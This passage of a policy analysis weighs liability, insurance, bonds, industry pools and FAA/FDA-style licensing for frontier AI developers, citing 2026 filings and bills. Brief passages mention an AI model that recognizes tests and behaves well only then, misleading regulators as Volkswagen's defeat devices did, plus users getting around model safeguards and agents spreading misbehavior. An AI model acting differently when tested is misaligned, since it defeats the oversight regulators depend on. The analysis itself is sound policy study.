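The developer in the example, with $100 billion, is fairly realistic. Anthropic, a leading developer, filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money on hand at $131 billion. Among companies that are not banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at the end of June, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. The share sale was expected to add about $100 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026.

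A company as rich as Anthropic can pay for almost any individual lawsuit. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover, was a little over 1% of its cash. But a $1 trillion disaster would cost about 30 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year, which *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) gives as $33.24 billion.

The company's cash may understate its incentive to take the precaution, though. Investors expected the company to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, and its owners could lose all of that in a bankruptcy. With $1.8 trillion at stake, they would bear the full $1 trillion of damages in the example, so the precaution would save them $10 billion and they would take it. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a harder case from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does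 $5 trillion of damage. Ball valued the company at $800 billion, but even at $2 trillion it could cover at most 40% of the harm.

Victims could probably collect much less than the company was worth before the accident. Most of that value comes from expected future profit, which a disaster could destroy. Other creditors would also make claims. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets collect from those assets before accident victims do.

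Insurance adds little at this scale. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company thinks a catastrophic AI incident could be too large or too unfamiliar for all insurers combined to cover (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 0.03% of $1 trillion, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower.

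### Compulsory insurance

Companies that cannot pay for the worst harm have little reason to insure against it. Suppose someone with $30,000 might do $100,000 of harm. If he bought full coverage, 70 percent of the premium would pay for harm that he would never have had to pay for himself. Shavell concludes that a judgment-proof company that cares only about its average profit will buy no liability insurance, but a legislature can require it to.

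Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives an example of how compulsory insurance helps. A person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so without insurance he expects to pay $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of coverage, a fair premium is $5,000, and he will think harder about whether the activity is worth it. If the insurer can see how careful he is, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.9% lowers his premium by $500, while the same reduction without insurance saves him only $100.

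In the AI example, the developer would need $400 billion of coverage, more than anyone sells, for the precaution to break even. The precaution would then lower a fair premium by $4 billion and the developer's expected loss of its own assets by $1 billion, which together equal the precaution's $5 billion cost.

Insurance has a more basic weakness when insurers cannot see how careful a company is. The premium then stays the same whatever the company does, so a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its staff, the utility may train them worse than it would if it were uninsured and had its own $200 million at risk.

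An insurer can easily observe only some of the care an AI developer takes. It can check whether agents under test have internet access, but it would struggle to judge how thoughtfully the staff read the transcripts. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, using cases from nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity, that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. If so, these developers would have a reason to keep better records, which would help insurers judge their care.

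### Minimum assets and bonds

A law could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell prefers compulsory insurance if insurers can observe how much care a company takes, but an asset requirement may be better if they cannot, since it leaves the company's own money at stake. However, it also excludes companies that ought to operate. He imagines a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of harm but, because accidents are unlikely, has an expected harm of only $100,000. A requirement of $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. For this reason, the best requirement is always lower than the worst possible harm. In AI, a very high requirement would leave only a few very large companies, the "oligopoly" that Lonsdale warned about.

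A bond secures the money before any harm occurs. Mining companies in the United States, for example, have to provide financial guarantees that they will restore the land. A bond protects victims from a developer that spends its money before they can sue, but the developer still has to find the money or persuade somebody to guarantee it.

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors, who lend a sum that a separate fund holds, receive interest, and lose the sum if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes these bonds for extreme AI risks that ordinary insurance cannot handle, and argues that they could push developers toward tougher safety standards. The pressure would come from the interest rate, which should be higher for a developer that investors consider dangerous.

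Catastrophe bonds can raise only a limited amount. The entire market, most of which covers storms and earthquakes, passed $50 billion in 2025, about an eighth of the $400 billion in the example. Unpredictability also makes it hard to specify in advance which disasters a bond should cover. A bond that pays out only after a cyberattack would not compensate victims of a pandemic. The bond could instead pay out whenever total losses exceed some figure, but victims may then wait years while experts add up the losses and argue over whether AI caused them.

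### Industry pools and the Price-Anderson Act

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies jointly pay the damages that one of them cannot. Riskier companies would pay a larger share, under a formula that might use their computing power and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits, uses similar formulas to charge banks.

Suppose five developers with $100 billion each formed such a pool. Victims of a $1 trillion disaster could collect up to $500 billion. The developer that caused it would still lose only its own $100 billion, so the precaution would still save it only $1 billion. But the precaution would also save the other four developers a total of $4 billion, so they would have good reason to insist on it and check that it was taken.

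The proposed formula would not by itself encourage a developer to take the precaution, because the developer would use as much computing power as before and its share would hardly change. The competitors would need a right to inspect one another's companies and set conditions, which could help them form the cartel that Sacks feared. They might also be short of money at the same time, because a disaster caused by one AI company could ruin the value of all of them.

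The United States has had a pool for nuclear power since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when companies were unwilling to build reactors under unlimited liability. The Act has three parts:

- The operator of a large plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion.
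- The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

The Act makes payment quicker and more certain, and operators have never had to make the shared contributions. But it weakens deterrence, because the operator responsible for an accident contributes no more per reactor to the shared layer than the others do. An AI developer with the same $16 billion cap would save at most $160 million by taking the $5 billion precaution. Nuclear safety therefore depends on other things, including federal licensing and the operators' fear of losing the plant. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the operators also set up an institute to inspect one another, which suggests that companies whose fortunes depend on one another will sometimes police themselves.

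### Compensation funds

The funds proposed by Howell and by Erdélyi and Erdélyi would pay victims when the responsible company could not, or when nobody could establish who was responsible. They would be particularly useful for harm from open-weight models, where the victim may never find anyone to sue. Their effect on safety depends on how they raise money.

Petrol stations provide some evidence that charging by risk reduces harm. Many American states have used public funds to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, and typically charged stations the same whether their tanks were old or new. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) estimates that leaks fell by more than 20% when Michigan closed its fund and stations had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for risky tanks. A fund for AI could charge by risk too, but its staff would then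 have to assess each developer, as a private insurer would.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil describes the underlying problem as harm to third parties that no buyer or seller pays for. Because developers will never pay for the largest disasters, he would have courts collect the money earlier, by adding punitive damages after smaller accidents that show a developer was risking a larger one.

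Suppose the danger in the example can also cause a warning accident that does $100 million of harm. The warning accident is ten times as likely as the disaster, so its chance is 20% without the precaution and 10% with it, and only one of the two can happen. The disaster would leave $900 billion unpaid, so the expected shortfall without the precaution is 2% of that, or $18 billion. The developer can pay $90 billion in punitive damages after a warning accident, which would make up for the shortfall because 20% of $90 billion is also $18 billion. The precaution would then save the developer $9 billion in expected punitive damages and $1 billion in expected damages for the disaster (plus a trivial amount in ordinary damages for the warning accident), which matches the $10 billion it saves society.

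American courts probably could not award these punitive damages. They normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The ratio in the example is 900 to 1. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the award would be $900 million, and the precaution would save the developer only about $90 million of it. A legislature could allow punitive damages without malice, but it could not change the constitutional limit.

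The remedy also gives up the main advantage liability has in the argument from unpredictability, because the judge, like a regulator, would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that has not happened. Doubling the estimated probability would double the award.

Some disasters also happen without warning. Chen and Hua's result about targeted research applies here too, because a developer could fix the fault that causes the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. The developer would also have a $90 billion incentive to conceal a warning.

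### Whether insurers can price unpredictable behavior

Insurers need to predict only how often a system will fail, and for common failures they can estimate that rate through testing. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun offering a policy developed by the start-up Armilla for losses from faulty AI tools. Armilla assesses the customer's system beforehand. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time at first but only 85% later, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

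Rare and severe harm is much harder to price. Koh and Sanguanmoo cited forecasters whose estimates of extreme AI risk differed by a factor of about 100. If the annual chance of a full payout were 0.02%, a fair premium for $10 billion of coverage would be $2 million, while at 2% it would be $200 million. An insurer that charged the lower premium might go bankrupt, and a developer that believed the lower estimate would refuse to pay the higher premium.

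Losses that occur together are also a problem for insurers. A single faulty update to a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, and misbehavior can spread from one agent to another, as it did in Vaid's experiments. Having more customers would not make an insurer safer if they all used the same model.

Some insurers have tried to exclude AI from their coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. Guerreiro and colleagues interpret such efforts as a sign of uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. That October, Insurance Journal reported that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance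 broker, had warned that AI exclusions could create uncertainty.

Insurance exclusions affect rich and poor companies differently. A leading developer that loses its coverage has more of its own money at stake, which may make it more careful. A small clinic that uses an AI assistant and loses its coverage may be unable to pay the patients it harms.

Despite the exclusions, other companies have started selling specialized AI coverage. When an insurer removes a risk from its general policies, it creates demand for a separate policy. But the new policies mostly cover failures that are frequent enough to measure, not the rarer ones that create the judgment-proof problem for leading developers.

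### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that sells this coverage will usually set conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. A requirement to test a system or isolate its agents applies before any harm occurs, so it works like an advance rule written by a private company. If the law also forbids release without insurance, an insurer's refusal to cover a system has the same effect as a regulator's refusal to license it. If a legislature chose liability with compulsory insurance because officials cannot predict AI behavior, underwriters would have to predict it instead.

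Insurers may set safety requirements better than regulators do, because they lose money if they are too lax and lose customers if they are too strict, whereas a regulator mainly hears about the times it was too lax. The fall in leaks from fuel tanks is good evidence that insurers' prices can change behavior. But those insurers knew what made a tank leak and had many past leaks to learn from, while insurers of a new AI model don't know what would make it cause harm and have few past cases to study.

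There is also evidence that insurance can make people less careful. In a 2004 study of compulsory car insurance in the United States, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that wider coverage led to more traffic deaths. Car insurers raise prices after an accident, but they cannot watch how each customer drives.

An insurer has no financial incentive to prevent harm above the policy limit. If it has sold the developer $1 billion of coverage, the precaution in the example reduces its expected payments by $10 million, so it has no reason to insist that the developer spend $5 billion. Insurers can therefore be effective regulators of harm they would have to pay for, but the insurer would pay none of the $999 billion above the limit, and the developer could not pay most of it either. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues for strict liability because a single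 failure could do more harm than any victim or insurer could absorb. Making the developer strictly liable for that harm would not give it the money to pay for it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects cases in which insurers reduced harm and cases in which they failed to. It finds that insurers can be most useful against catastrophic accidents, where companies would otherwise take too little care. In AI, it finds, this would require government action. It suggests making coverage of catastrophic risks compulsory, encouraging a specialized insurer or one developers own jointly, and forbidding a developer to meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns.

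## How licensing can work when behavior is unpredictable

A license requirement can stop a developer from risking harm that it could never pay for. The regulator has to decide whether to grant the license without knowing everything the system will do. Drug and aircraft regulators have made such decisions for decades, although premise 2 of the argument from unpredictability implies that nobody can make them usefully. They ask applicants for evidence about how often a product fails, and they keep monitoring it after approval.

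### Who has to prove what

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) agrees with Howell that AI systems can be unpredictable but draws the opposite conclusion. It proposes making high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, education or policing, unlawful by default. To get a license, a provider would have to show that its system meets clear requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability.

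The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose nobody can establish whether a new hiring system discriminates. The company can keep using it if rejected applicants have to prove that it does, but can't start using it if the company first has to prove that it doesn't. Unpredictability therefore hurts whichever side bears the burden of proof, but does not show which side should bear it.

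Malgieri and Pasquale prefer to put the burden on the provider partly because it is hard to take a product away from people who rely on it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, which distressed some users. Malgieri and Pasquale think the orders were justified, but that by then anything the authority did would have caused some harm.

A license can also allow one use of a system and forbid another. Researchers found tiny tremors in the mouse movements of people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. Malgieri and Pasquale would let health care providers use this finding for early diagnosis, but would refuse a license to a company that meant to discriminate against people with the tremor. An official can make that distinction without predicting any single output. This distinction is harder to apply to a general-purpose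 model, because its developer cannot list everything people will do with it.

### An approval process for advanced models

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much more detailed process for the most capable models, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical federal agency would have to approve a model once before training and again before release.

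| Stage | What the developer submits | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The computing power it intends to use | Whether the model needs approval |
| Before training | Design, timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities, safety and security measures | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results along the way, and a plan for the final tests | Whether to pause training, and what the model must achieve |
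| Final testing | Results and arguments for each requirement | Whether and where the developer may release the model |
| After release | Incident reports and new test results | Whether the permit continues |

The process applies to any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers know this number in advance, and officials can check it because training on that scale requires large data centers. The agency can therefore decide whether a model needs a license without predicting its behavior. But computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and that a model with 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. So the agency could also review a smaller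 model if its design was unusual.

Before training starts, the developer must forecast, with a margin of error, how well the model will perform at several points along the way. If the results fall outside the margin, the developer must revise its forecasts, and the agency may require stronger safeguards or pause the training. The agency can therefore respond to unpredictability even if nobody can explain why a forecast was wrong. But these forecasts mostly concern abilities, and a model can be as capable as expected and still misbehave in unexpected ways.

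The developer runs most of the final tests. The agency observes some, repeats a sample, preferably kept secret, and can run its own tests with full access to the model. The FAA similarly sends its own pilots on test flights. Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows why regulators need to check. The company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving, and misled regulators until an employee told them the truth in August 2015. An AI model that recognizes a test could mislead a regulator in much the same way, even if its developer didn't intend it.

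*Certified Safe* sets the standard of proof at "overwhelming confidence" that the model meets each requirement on an agreed list. Aircraft requirements can be very exact. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. A requirement for AI might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test. Where no single number is enough, the developer would use several kinds of evidence to argue in writing that the model is acceptably safe.

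According to *Certified Safe*, it is especially difficult both to write a complete list of requirements and to show that a model meets them. Approval gives assurance only about the dangers the list covers.

A permit's conditions have to deal with behavior that the agency can't predict before approval. The permit names the settings in which the developer may use the model and forbids all others. It can also require monitoring, security and an emergency shutdown procedure. After release, the developer reports accidents and near misses and keeps testing the model, because new tools can make an old model more capable. If the developer breaks the conditions, the agency can fine it or suspend or revoke the permit. The agency can also order a recall if a danger appears only after approval.

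### What drug and aircraft regulators do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies test a drug on people in stages, starting with a few dozen and ending with thousands. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the side effect could still occur in as many as one in 1,000 people, by the 3/n bound. That could mean 1,000 cases once a million people take the drug. The FDA approves drugs despite this uncertainty and, according to *Certified Safe*, reviews new data on them every six to twelve months.

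The agency's best-known success involved a harm its reviewer had not predicted. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer in charge, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Doctors did not publicly connect the drug with severe birth defects until late 1961. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but *Certified Safe* counts only 17 abnormal births in the United States. Because the company had to prove that the drug was safe, Kelsey was able to prevent many more without knowing that it harmed unborn children. This is a clear counterexample to premise 2. It doesn't show that such caution always does more good than harm, since the same demand for evidence also delays good drugs.

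Aircraft regulators rely more on targets for failure rates. In large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash should normally occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the rate from the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

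10^−5 × 10^−5 = 10^−10

or one in ten billion. The calculation is badly wrong if one fault can disable both systems.

American commercial aviation has an excellent overall safety record. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths between 2010 and 2024, a period with more than ten million flights a year. That is about one death per 70 million flights. The count ends before January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit, so the record does not measure the effect of certification alone.

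The Boeing 737 MAX was a serious failure of the same process. Software that could push the aircraft's nose down relied on a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people, 189 in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement in 2014 and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. The danger was not especially unpredictable, but the FAA lacked information that Boeing had. The FAA also grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, which grounding it after the first would have prevented.

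### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug stays the same after its trial, but a developer may change an AI model every few weeks. *Certified Safe* would let a developer retrain a model to fix a safety problem without first withdrawing it, as long as the developer told the agency and repeated some of the tests if the change was significant. This would save time, but an unexpected side effect of the change could go unnoticed.

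AI models also have more uses than drugs do. A drug company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular disease, whereas people may use one chatbot for medical advice, programming and companionship. Tests for one use provide little information about another. Limiting a permit to certain settings helps, but a permit for a public chatbot would still cover a very wide range of conversations.

Finally, some users try to make AI fail. Patients rarely try to provoke side effects, so the rate of side effects in a drug trial is a reasonable guide to the rate afterwards. But a person who finds a way around a model's safeguards can publish the method, and a failure that was very rare in testing may suddenly become common. A second AI that checks the first may help less than a second hydraulic system does in an aircraft, because the same method may work on both AIs.

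### The two errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful system or by refusing a good one. How much evidence it should demand depends on which error would do more harm.

Suppose a good system would bring benefits of $1 billion, and a harmful one would do net harm of H billion dollars. Let q be the chance that the system is harmful, given all the evidence. The regulator should approve the system if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

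(1 − q) × 1 > q × H, which means q < 1/(1 + H)

The regulator can accept a risk of up to 10% if the harm would be $9 billion, but only up to 1% if it would be $99 billion.

These limits assume that all the harm will occur. If the regulator would notice the problem and withdraw the permit after a tenth of the harm has occurred, it can replace H with H/10.

| Harm if nobody stops the system | Highest acceptable q if the harm is irreversible | Highest acceptable q if the regulator can stop it after a tenth of the harm |
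|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | 10% | 53% |
| $99 billion | 1% | 9% |
| $999 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

The ability to stop a system early makes the acceptable risk five to ten times as high. A regulator that cannot improve its estimate of q can therefore make approval safer by requiring a release that is easier to reverse. For example, it could let a developer offer a model through the developer's own computers but not publish it for download. Once people have downloaded copies, the left-hand limits apply.

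With stricter testing, a regulator approves fewer harmful systems but refuses more good ones. Suppose 100 developers each apply to license one system, and 10 of the systems are harmful. If the regulator uses a test that passes 90% of the good systems and catches 90% of the harmful ones, it refuses 9 good systems and approves 1 harmful one. If it also required a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes were independent of the first's, it would refuse about 17 good systems and approve 0.1 harmful ones on average.

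The second test would cost $8.1 billion in lost benefits. If a harmful system does $99 billion of harm, the test would prevent $89.1 billion of it and be well worth requiring. If it does $9 billion of harm, the test would prevent $8.1 billion and only break even. But two tests together are this accurate only if they make different mistakes, and a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass both.

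### Rules that need less prediction

The regulator in this example still has to estimate q. Other advance rules require less estimation because they concern the developer's conduct rather than the model's future behavior.

| Rule | How an inspector could check it | What officials have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations | Test conversations | Whether real users will behave like the testers |
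| The developer isolates agents during tests | Inspect the network | Almost nothing about the agents |
| The developer protects the model from theft | Attempt a break-in | How capable the thieves will be |
| The developer reports serious incidents within a fixed time | Compare reports with internal records | Nothing about any particular incident |
| The developer can shut the model down | Hold a drill | Whether the shutdown will also work in an emergency |

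The first rule is about an outcome, so it depends heavily on premise 1. The others would be useful even if nobody could predict how the model would behave. But a developer could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model, and officials have to know roughly which precautions are worth requiring.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 that is mainly about the last rule. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order up to $20 million a day. Even the larger fine may be too small to make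 the largest developers comply. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so a company of that size could afford to disobey for some time.

The government had already stopped two models that June without a licensing law. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and on another model, Mythos 5. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode shows that a government can act quickly on a danger discovered after release, at least when the model runs on the developer's computers, but also that an improvised order can cut off many people it doesn't cover.

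*Certified Safe* points out that a regulator able to force a recall would in practice control releases too, as a licensing regulator does, because a developer would have little reason to release a model that the regulator was about to recall.

### Proposals made in 2026

American politicians and companies proposed several forms of approval in 2026. They differ most in who has to prove what.

The Ban Superintelligence Act would put the burden on developers by requiring permits for work on "advanced" AI. Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting the bill. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the permits. Its secretary would decide what counts as advanced, could change the definition as technology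 improved, and would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The flexible definition avoids the problem of a fixed computing threshold, but it gives one official a lot of power and makes it harder for developers to know in advance what they need a permit for.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a less restrictive bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not yet settled how much power the government would have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government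 experts to test their models. Without such a requirement, the government would often have to rely on the developer for the evidence it needed to block a release.

Anthropic's own draft, which became public in October, would make blocking a model much harder. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics objected to the casualty threshold, saying the bill would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

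The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. A 5% chance of a $100 billion disaster at some unknown time has an expected cost of $5 billion, but a judge might not consider it imminent. In 1960, nobody could have shown that thalidomide posed an imminent threat. When a system's behavior is unpredictable, a rule like this favors release, whereas a license favors delay. The draft would protect developers from officials who block good systems on weak evidence, but it would also let more harmful systems through.

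### Objections and replies

Regulators may not understand AI well enough to judge an application. *Certified Safe* leaves open whether an agency could hire enough skilled people. Malgieri and Pasquale accept a similar criticism of the European bodies that would write technical standards, and reply that those bodies would need more money and authority. License fees could cover some of the expense, as drug companies' fees do at the FDA. Requiring the developer to produce the evidence also helps, though officials still have to be able to recognize a bad argument.

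The process in *Certified Safe* is vulnerable to regulatory capture because the developer and the agency plan the tests together. Putting independent experts on the board that reviews each application would reduce the risk, as would secret checks. *Certified Safe* also recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021. None of these measures would prevent a government from appointing officials who approve everything, in which case liability would be the only remaining check.

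**Delay.** The FDA takes six to ten months to review a drug application after the trials end. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and released a successor in November, so several versions would come out during a review that long. *Certified Safe* would save time by planning the tests during training and letting officials examine results as they arrive. It still considers the effect on America's lead in AI one of the hardest problems. Separate approval by each state could make the delays worse. *Certified Safe* calls for federal legislation for the broader reason that state-by-state approval is unlikely to be effective. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a libertarian Cato Institute critique of Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, also warns that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

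Licensing can be a barrier to small firms, which are less able than large companies to afford lawyers and months of testing. *Certified Safe* considers this problem manageable because few small firms can afford to train a model above the computing threshold. But as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models, and a lower one would cover more small firms. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people. They would not exempt small providers altogether, since a start-up that scores students can do serious harm.

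A license required only at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A developer may also use an unreleased model to do research or to build the next one. *Certified Safe* would therefore require approval before training and treat use within the company as a form of release. But it ranks unauthorized use, including secret use within the company, among the hardest enforcement problems. One defense it suggests is protecting employees who report violations. It also notes that a company would first have to train the model, and that regulators can detect training on that scale.

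*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses a narrower proposal that would require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, but he finds this proposal more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, which would first need a clear definition of self-improvement. He asks, however, who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them. If the developer did both, the requirement would add little to what a careful company already does. An outside agency could decide instead, but it would need access to models that developers keep secret even from their customers.

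## Combining advance rules with liability

A legislature seldom has to choose between advance rules and liability, although the argument from unpredictability ends in a choice between them. A legal system that applies both to the same activity is a mixed regime. Drivers, for example, need a license and also pay for the accidents they cause. A system can pass every test an authority requires and still hurt somebody, and in most industries the victim can then sue.

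### A low minimum with liability above it

The two-developer example, with a cheaper precaution added, shows why combining advance rules with liability can work better than using either alone. As before, an accident would do $100 million of harm if A caused it and $500 million if B did. Full care costs $10 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%. Suppose basic care costs $2 million and lowers the chance to 7%. Ideally, A takes basic care and B takes full care, for a net gain of $21 million.

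If a regulator cannot tell A from B and uses rules alone, its best option is to require full care from both, which wastes money at A. Liability alone, with a 60% chance of a lawsuit, leads B to take full care, but A does nothing because basic care would save it only $1.8 million in expected damages. If the regulator requires basic care and victims can also sue, A takes basic care because of the rule and B takes full care because of the lawsuits.

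| Chance of a lawsuit | Gain from liability alone | Gain from the best rule alone | Gain from a basic rule plus liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $13 million | $16 million | $14 million |
| 60% | $20 million | $16 million | $21 million |
| 100% | $21 million | $16 million | $21 million |

Shavell proved a general version of this in his 1983 model. When both instruments apply, a company that could do harm h takes care of

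max(s, x_L(h))

where s is the standard and x_L(h) is the care that liability alone would lead it to take. The standard therefore constrains only the less dangerous companies, and the regulator can set it lower than if it had no help from the courts. In his numerical example, adding liability lowers the best standard from $86.12 to $70 if companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and only companies that would do less than about $13,000 of harm have to change their behavior. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance, the best standard is $76.

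Either instrument can also add nothing. If companies have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, liability pushes none of them above the $86.12 standard, so it doesn't improve safety. A rule adds nothing if every company knows its risk, expects a lawsuit and can pay in full. Between these extremes, the best minimum depends on what the regulator knows that companies do not. When Shavell added a part of the harm that only the regulator could see, the best minimum was zero if that part was zero, $70 if it was $10,000, as companies expected, and $81 if it was $20,000.

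Unpredictability weakens this argument for combining rules with liability, because the gain depends on B knowing that it is dangerous. If neither developer knows its type and the chance of a lawsuit is 60%, both take only basic care and the gain falls to $14 million, so the regulator should go back to requiring full care from both. Liability still gives the developers some reason to investigate, since B would save $1 million by moving to full care once it knew it was dangerous. But anyone who defends a mixed regime for AI on Shavell's grounds has to assume that developers know something useful about their own systems, even if only what their precautions cost.

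### When nobody knows what a court will demand

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave a different reason for combining advance rules with liability. They studied negligence and assumed that companies are unsure how careful a court will expect them to be.

Suppose proper care costs a developer $4 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%. Extra care costs $6 million and lowers it to 4%, which is not worthwhile, because the last $2 million prevents only $1 million of expected harm. The developer adds the cost of care to the damages it expects to pay:

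| What the developer expects from the court | No care | Proper care | Extra care | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only if it took less than proper care | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million | Proper care |
| Liability for certain with no care, 50% of the time with proper care, never with extra care | $10 million | $6.5 million | $6 million | Extra care |
| Liability 50%, 40% and 30% of the time | $5 million | $6 million | $7.2 million | No care |

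A little uncertainty makes the developer too careful, because some extra spending protects it from lawsuits. When uncertainty is high, the developer becomes careless because its conduct hardly affects the court's decision. A rule requiring proper care corrects the carelessness in the last row, since the developer must then choose between $6 million and $7.2 million. Kolstad and his coauthors also found that the rule should be less strict than it would be without liability.

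The last row plausibly describes AI. American courts have decided very few cases about how a company should test agents, and when an agent behaves in a new way, a judge has little to compare it with. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to add a rule, even a crude one, to negligence law. It is a weaker reason to add one in the second row's case, where the developer needs an assurance that proper care will be enough.

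### Rich and poor developers

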